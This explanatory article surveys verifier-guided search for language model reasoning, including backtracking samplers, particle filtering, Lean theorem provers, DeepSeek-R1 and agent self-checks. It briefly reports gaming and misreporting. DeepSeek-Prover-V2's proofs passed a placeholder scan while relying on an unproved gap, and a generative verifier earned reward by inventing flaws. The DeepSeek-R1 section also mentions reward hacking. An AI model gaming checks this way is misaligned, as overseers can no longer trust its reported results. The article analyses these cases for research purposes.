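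If the scores were exact, VGB would be equally likely to go forward or back, because a prefix's value is the average value of its continuations. The search is more likely to go back when a prefix is overrated and more likely to go forward when it is underrated.

Wrong scores for partial solutions affect how long VGB needs to run, but they don't bias the final result if it runs long enough. In the long run, the time VGB spends at any prefix is proportional to the total weight of the moves connected to it. A finished solution has only one such connection, to the prefix one step shorter, with weight P(solution) · score of the solution. If the final check is exact, VGB therefore reaches each finished solution in the right proportion.

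### What VGB guarantees and what it costs

The main guarantee of Rohatgi and colleagues requires an exact check of finished solutions and a score for every prefix that is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. For a solution of H steps, VGB then comes close to the right distribution after a number of moves that grows as

H² · (1 + ε)⁴.

VGB needs about H² moves to travel H steps because it goes back about as often as forward. A run may also end partway through a solution, and repeating it until it ends on a finished solution raises the total to about H³ moves. A modified version brings this back to H². Even so, a solution ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many moves, while beam search needs only ten times as many verifier calls. Each move also requires scores for several possible steps, and the moves have to run one after another.

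The condition on the scores is demanding because it limits the ratio between the score and the true value. If the true value is 0.01 and ε is 1, the score must lie between 0.005 and 0.02. Park and colleagues found that for one generator that solves 14% of AIME problems, PRM scores were about 0.5 too high on average. With an error of this size, a factor of about 4.6, the formula allows for about 450 times as many moves as with exact scores. A verifier that gives zero to a prefix that can still succeed violates the condition for any ε.

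Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a result that requires the ratios to be good only on average, over prefixes of the solutions the search should find. It doesn't need an exact final check, but its bound on the number of moves grows as H⁵, and it provides only the weaker guarantee that VGB gives most good solutions a reasonable chance of appearing. Best-of-N can then choose among those solutions. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a limit on the difference between scores and true values isn't enough for any efficient algorithm. Brier score and ECE both measure differences, so a low value of either doesn't establish that a verifier is accurate enough for VGB.

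The experiments mainly compared VGB with a method that chooses steps the same way but doesn't backtrack. In most experiments, VGB stopped at the first finished solution, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

- On the task with the letters a, b and c, VGB with a trained verifier came closer to the right distribution, and its advantage grew with length.
- On a task designed to make the verifier's feedback late, VGB found a correct text in less time.
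- On strings of balanced brackets, no tested setting of two common methods that choose among blocks of text was both more accurate and more varied.
- When a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The types of object in the test cases and the share of distinct ones were about the same.
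- On sentences that had to avoid the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's text more coherent across a wide range of settings.

These benefits mostly required extra computation. None of the tasks was a multi-step mathematics problem, so the experiments don't show whether VGB would help with the searches described earlier. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the method to models that can fill in text in any order, under the same condition on ratios.

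### Many prefixes in parallel

*Particle filtering* avoids VGB's long sequence of moves by keeping N prefixes at once. In each round, the generator adds a step to every prefix. The search then draws N survivors at random, with chances proportional to the new score divided by the old one, so a prefix whose score has risen may survive in several copies. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the distance from the right distribution is at most

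H · √(A(E + 1)/N),

where A limits how much a single step can raise the true value and E measures the verifier's error. To keep this bound fixed, N must grow with the square of the length, but the search needs only H rounds.

They also prove that every method of this kind needs more prefixes as solutions get longer, even if all scores are within a factor of about 20 of the true values. A method can avoid this only by letting later scores influence which earlier prefixes survive. The required number grows so slowly that the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

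On 500 MATH problems, particle filtering with 32 prefixes was at least as accurate as best-of-32 for the vast majority of problems. Golowich and colleagues then made the process reward model's scores more or less extreme on ten of the problems. According to the theory, scores further from the true values should have made the search worse, but they often made it more accurate. Golowich and colleagues suspect that extreme scores remove wrong prefixes more effectively, though they also remove some good ones. Losing good prefixes can keep the search from matching the right distribution, which includes every kind of correct solution, but the search needs only one correct solution to answer a math problem.

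### What a prefix verifier makes possible

Despite these errors, scoring prefixes can save a search many generator calls. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how many calls a search needs with and without a perfect prefix verifier, which accepts a prefix exactly when some continuation of it is valid.

Suppose each generator call writes one random binary digit and the only valid text is D zeros. Writing complete texts until one is valid takes D · 2^D calls on average. A search with a prefix verifier can redo each digit until it is right, which takes an average of two calls per digit, or 2D in total. For 20 digits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

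Some tasks are infeasible for any method that can check only finished texts. In one, the text must contain an even number of ones, but the generator can produce such a text only after one secret prefix of D − 1 digits. A search has to guess the prefix, which takes at least 2^(D−1) calls in the worst case. In another, each digit indicates whether a given weight is included, and the included weights must add up to a target. Checking a selection is easy, but finding one that meets the target is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

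A perfect prefix verifier makes both tasks easy, since the search needs at most one verifier call per possible symbol at each position. But for the second task, the verifier would have to determine whether the remaining weights can reach the target, which is as hard as the original problem.

Even a perfect yes-or-no verifier doesn't make a search choose evenly among valid texts. Suppose a search writes three random binary digits, at least one of which must be zero. The verifier accepts any first two digits, but after 11 it accepts only 0. The search therefore writes 110 a quarter of the time and each of the other six valid strings an eighth of the time.

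In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) study how much backtracking a search needs. In their example, each of n steps has a 50% chance of being right, and a wrong step leads to a dead end. Independent attempts need on the order of 2^n steps, while a search that can return to its last good prefix needs 2n. They prove that a search never has to delete more than the latest step if it has the exact expected number of remaining steps from each prefix. It keeps generating from its best prefix until it finds a better one.

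Azarmehr and colleagues prove that a search with errors in its estimates can still be efficient if the errors are random and it can average repeated estimates. If the errors are small but can follow the worst possible pattern, no efficient search exists. VGB tolerates any pattern of errors within its allowed ratio, probably because it uses the continuation value instead of the expected number of remaining steps. In the example, with 500 correct steps to go, one more correct step lowers the expected number of remaining steps from 1,000 to 998, a change that a 1% error can hide, but it doubles the continuation value.

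A version of the method solved 81% of the number puzzles from *Tree of Thoughts* with 15,300 tokens each, while *Tree of Thoughts* solved 74% with 19,200. The 81% is the better of two runs, so the real advantage may be smaller.

### How far to go back

Deleting one step is enough only if the verifier detects the mistake immediately. Botta and colleagues tested longer deletions with a small language model trained on strings of 32 brackets. They collected prefixes after which the model had made a mistake, deleted some brackets from the end and let the model continue.

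| Brackets deleted | Valid completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

All of these prefixes were still valid, but their mix of brackets was rare in the training data, which made the model prone to errors. Deleting more of the unusual text made the model more likely to recover.

A search can use a trained verifier to decide when to backtrack. In one experiment, the verifier was a single layer that read the model's hidden states and classified about 93% of cases correctly. When the search could delete six brackets up to four times, 92.1% of completions were valid, although the verifier had trained on errors from many of the same prefixes. On 10,000 new prompts with unusual brackets, allowing up to four deletions of four brackets each reduced errors from 240 to 179.

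They then had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, write test cases for a Python function. The next table shows the share of the 800 requested test cases that were correct and distinct, with up to four deletions of four tokens each.

| Sampling method | No deletions | With deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the least likely tokens | 66.0% | 71.4% |
| Allowing all tokens | 50.4% | 63.9% |
| Allowing all tokens, with more randomness | 26.9% | 44.0% |

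Backtracking helped most when the sampling method produced more errors. In the first row, the gain is only slightly larger than its standard error. With a perfect verifier, the search would have reached 71.9% there, so the trained verifier's errors barely lowered the result.

Wider selection did worse on this task. Choosing the best of two candidates for each line gave 68.4%, the best of four 62.3% and the best of eight 55.9%. Repetition may explain part of the drop, because the measure counts only distinct test cases.

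The evidence that going back too far does harm is weaker. Botta and colleagues list 62.2% for deletions of ten tokens, compared with the 71.4% for four, and suggest that rewriting more text gives the generator more chances to make mistakes. But the same 62.2% appears among their results for sampling that allows all tokens, where deletions of four gave 63.9%. If the figure belongs there, the difference between deleting four tokens and ten is well within measurement error.

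## Exact checkers, and reasoning without step scores

A search with an imperfect verifier can return a wrong solution because the verifier scored it too highly. In formal mathematics, a program can check a finished proof exactly, which prevents this error. Many recent reasoning models avoid it by writing one long solution with no verifier scoring the steps.

### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing proofs in a formal language and checking them. Lean, which the systems below use, keeps a list of *goals*, which are the statements still to prove. A person or a language model enters a *tactic*, a command that either proves a goal or replaces it with others. Suppose the goal is to show that n + k ≤ m + k for whole numbers with n ≤ m. Induction on k replaces it with two goals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. When no goals remain, Lean's *kernel*,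 the small program at its core, checks the complete proof against the rules of logic.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the search doesn't need to estimate the probability that the proof is correct, because the kernel rejects wrong proofs, while incomplete unit tests can pass wrong programs. The search can stop at the first accepted proof, no matter how many attempts failed before it. However, the kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, so a bad translation can still lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim.

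For an unfinished proof, Lean confirms only that each tactic was legal. In the example, a tactic could legally replace the goal with n + k ≤ n and n ≤ m + k, because together they imply it. But n + k ≤ n is false whenever k is above zero, so this proof can't be finished. The search therefore still needs to estimate how likely each unfinished proof is to succeed. A bad estimate wastes time but can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

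### AlphaProof and an open system like it

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero, a learning method that had mastered chess and Go. AlphaProof searches over possible proof steps in Lean and trains on every proof that Lean verifies. At the 2024 olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean, it solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The two systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. AlphaProof spent part of its time training further on variations of the contest problems.

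Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, built an open system inspired by it, with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters. Each cycle of its tree search, or *simulation*, works as follows:

1. The search selects an unfinished proof.
2. The model proposes six tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs.
3. Lean runs the proposed tactics, and the search keeps those that work.
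4. The search passes the estimate back up the tree.

Once a proof has no goals left, the system replays it from the start and has Lean check the result. The selection rule favours the tactic with the largest value of

0.99ⁿ + c · P · √(visits to parent) / (1 + visits to child),

where n is the estimated number of further tactics, P is the probability the model gives to this tactic, and c grows with the number of visits. A proof that seems four tactics from the end gets 0.96 in the first term, and one that seems twenty away gets 0.82. These values are not chances of success, so calibration here means predicting the right length.

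The search also needs a rule for combining goals, since a proof with two open goals is finished only when both are proved. It uses the estimated number of tactics for the harder goal. If one goal seems to need 3 tactics and the other 8, the search treats the proof as 8 tactics from completion, not 11. It also works on the harder goal first, because proving the easier one is useless if the harder one fails.

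Wang and colleagues tested the system on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition-style problems stated in Lean, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Simulations per attempt | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 188 | 191 | 194 | 194 | 195 |

The largest setting allows 262,144 simulations per problem. The whole test took about three hours on 32 A100 GPUs and 800 processor cores, or an average of 24 GPU-minutes and ten core-hours per problem. Increasing the number of simulations sixteenfold solved only seven more problems.

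The learned estimate contributed little to the number of problems solved. When Wang and colleagues set it to zero for every state, the search still solved 193 problems, though its proofs were about 6% longer. One reason may be that the model learned its estimates only from successful proofs, which show how long a proof is but contain no dead ends like n + k ≤ n. The test does not measure any benefit during training, when the estimate guided the searches that produced the training data.

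Exact checking doesn't prevent errors in measuring how much work a proof takes. Because every tactic counts as one step, training favoured tactics that combine several operations. On 151 problems that early and late versions of the model all solved, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2. The median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and the median time Lean took to run one rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds.

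Other provers from 2026 also use learned scores for guidance and rely on Lean to check whether proofs are correct. *IneqAgent* (2026) gives equal weight to a language model's assessment of the remaining goals and a score based on Lean's checks. *VERITAS* (2026) keeps the part of a rejected proof before the first error and continues from there. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a value function to choose which failed proofs to revise.

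### Tree search against plain sampling

With an exact checker, a system can also just sample complete proofs until one passes. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) compared this with a tree search that used the same model and the same number of complete proof attempts. The tree consists of plans in ordinary language. The model proposes four next subgoals, writes complete Lean proofs based on each plan, and rates each subgoal. The search chooses which plan to extend by adding the rating to the share of proofs that pass Lean's check. PutnamBench takes its problems from an undergraduate competition.

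| Test, with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Attempts per problem | Sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 32 | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| miniF2F | 256 | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| PutnamBench | 32 | 18 of 659 | 26 of 659 |
| PutnamBench | 128 | 22 of 659 | 36 of 659 |

Writing 16 plans at once, without using any results to choose the next ones, reached only 81.7% on miniF2F, so the gain seems to come from the repeated selection. It is less clear which feedback is useful. The search reached 81.6% with the model's ratings alone, and Vamshi and Yang credit Lean's results with the rest. But Lean's share of the score stays at zero until a complete proof passes, which already solves the problem, so it can't help find the first proof.

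The same experiments show that an exact kernel must be used carefully. Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof by writing a placeholder, and it normally reports the gap. One model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, produced PutnamBench proofs that compiled and passed a text scan for the placeholder but still depended on it. Vamshi and Yang found these proofs by having Lean list the unproved assumptions behind every accepted proof. With 32 attempts, this check removed 11 of the 27 problems that tree search appeared to solve and 4 of the 13 that sampling appeared to solve. The two other models they tested produced no such proofs.

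### Why DeepSeek-R1 dropped step scores and tree search

Outside formal mathematics, the main objection to step-scored search is that strong reasoning models don't need it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to reason at length by rewarding correct final answers and adherence to a set format. The model solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt. It writes more tokens on harder problems, so it varies its computation without a separate search.

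The developers had tried PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search early on and abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research ideas develop, summarises their reasons:

- **PRMs.** In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether one is correct. A learned judge also leads to *reward hacking*, in which the generator learns to score well without reasoning better, and the judge needs retraining.
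- **Tree search.** A search over tokens has vastly more possible continuations than a game of chess. Limiting the number of extensions per node can trap the model in a local optimum. The value model that guides the search is hard to train, which kept the generator from improving through repeated searches.

These reasons against using the methods in training apply less to a search with a fixed generator. Such a search can still pick overrated candidates, but the generator doesn't learn to produce more of them. Most of the reasons also don't apply in Lean, where a tactic is a well-defined step, Lean checks whether it is legal, and the search chooses among a few whole tactics instead of single tokens. Repeated searches did improve the generator there. Five rounds of training on the results raised the number of miniF2F problems REAP solved from 134 to 191, with eight attempts per problem.

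DeepSeek-R1's training also used a verifier, a set of rules that check final answers. Guo and colleagues list a reliable verifier among the conditions for its success. They say that scaling up this kind of training remains an unsolved problem for tasks that lack a reliable verifier, such as writing.

### Evidence for and against the objection

Several results support the objection. Montgomery and colleagues' small verifier added little to majority voting when used with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Park and colleagues used another distilled version, and their single run of beam search, which pruned by step scores, did much worse than best-of-64. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites experiments in which search methods such as Tree of Thoughts did worse than a single written solution or a majority vote.

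A better generator can also raise scores far more than a change of search strategy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) tested three search strategies with the Math-Shepherd PRM. The strategies scored from 40.0 to 41.2 with a Mistral generator and from 77.6 to 79.4 with a Qwen generator.

Wei and colleagues report that tree search often improves results by 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming, where final answers are easy to check. But they compare it with generating a single solution by choosing the most probable token each time, which takes much less compute than tree search.

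Stronger evidence against the objection comes from using search in training, which DeepSeek-R1's developers had given up on. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds Monte Carlo tree search into the training of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The trained model averaged 62.95% on six math benchmarks, compared with 49.46% for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model it came from. Search accounts for only part of this gain, because the 50 training steps with tree search came on top of other training.

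Overall, the case against pruning a reasoning model's steps is stronger than the case against scoring its finished solutions.

### Half a million checks for one problem

Most proofs are written in ordinary language, which no program can check exactly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generative verifier to judge such proofs. It writes an analysis and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first, training rewarded only scores that matched those of human experts, so the verifier could earn full reward while inventing flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws exist. By this checker's ratings, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

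The final model both writes and checks proofs. On the hardest problems it runs this search:

1. It writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each.
2. It selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report flaws.
3. It writes a revised proof for each pair, which makes 512 new proofs.
4. It repeats the selection and revision for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

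The first step takes 4,096 checks. If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, as the stopping rule implies, each round adds 32,768. A search that runs to the limit would then generate 8,256 proofs and run 528,384 checks. This is about 50 times the 10,240 calls allowed in the largest beam search of Snell and colleagues, and each check requires generating an analysis as well as reading the proof.

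Such a search can use slow checks because the checks in each round are independent and can run in parallel. It has to wait for results at most 17 times, whereas a beam search has to wait after every step. But the total computation used for checking matters even more. Even if each analysis were only a tenth as long as a proof, 64 of them would contain 6.4 times as much text as the proof.

The stopping rule is strict because a proof must pass all 64 checks. Suppose a single check misses a certain flaw 90% of the time. If the checks err independently, all 64 miss it only 0.1% of the time. But among 512 proofs with such flaws, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. More checks don't help with a flaw that the model always misses. The rule can also reject correct proofs. If each check wrongly faults a correct proof 1% of the time, the proof passes all 64 only about half the time.

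Human experts graded the best proofs. The system solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 of 120, while the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that for the others the model usually identified the real flaws. They did not test whether fewer checks and more proofs would have done as well for the same compute. Generative verifiers often did worse in that comparison at smaller budgets.

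### When checking an agent's work helps

A check can also trigger a repair instead of choosing among candidates. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, derives when this helps. Suppose a piece of work is correct with probability p before the check, and define four rates:

- c is the share of errors that the check catches.
- r is the share of caught errors that the agent repairs.
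- f is the share of correct work that the check wrongly flags.
- b is the share of those false alarms in which the needless correction does damage.

Correct work stays correct with probability 1 − fb, and wrong work becomes correct with probability cr. After the check, the work is therefore correct with probability

p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

This is higher than p only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb,

so the errors repaired must outnumber the correct results damaged.

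Dastidar measured these rates in a commercial agent that edits spreadsheets. After each edit, an ordinary spreadsheet program recalculates the formulas, and a small language model compares the results with the task. If the model flags a problem, the agent tries to fix it. On 397 test tasks, the verdicts were:

| | Work was correct | Work was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check confirmed it | 357 | 32 |
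| Check flagged it | 0 | 8, of which the agent repaired 6 |

The check caught 8 of 40 errors (20%) with no false alarms, and the agent repaired six of them. These repairs raised accuracy from 89.75% to 91.25% on the full set of 400 tasks. The recalculation gives the actual results of the formulas, but the small model has to judge whether they are what the user wanted, and it missed most errors.

Dastidar saw no false alarms and so couldn't measure b, the damage rate, but the condition can still be checked. With p = 0.90 and cr = 0.15, the check helps as long as needless corrections ruin less than 1.7% of correct work. The true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, so the check would help even if every false alarm did damage. The limit is lower for a more reliable agent, falling to 0.15% at p = 0.99 with the same catch and repair rates.

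When the model that had edited the spreadsheet also did the comparison, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar suggests that a model tends to rationalise its own work. But the small model had also been specially trained for the comparison, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from its independence and how much from its training. The test was also a single run by the company that sells the agent.
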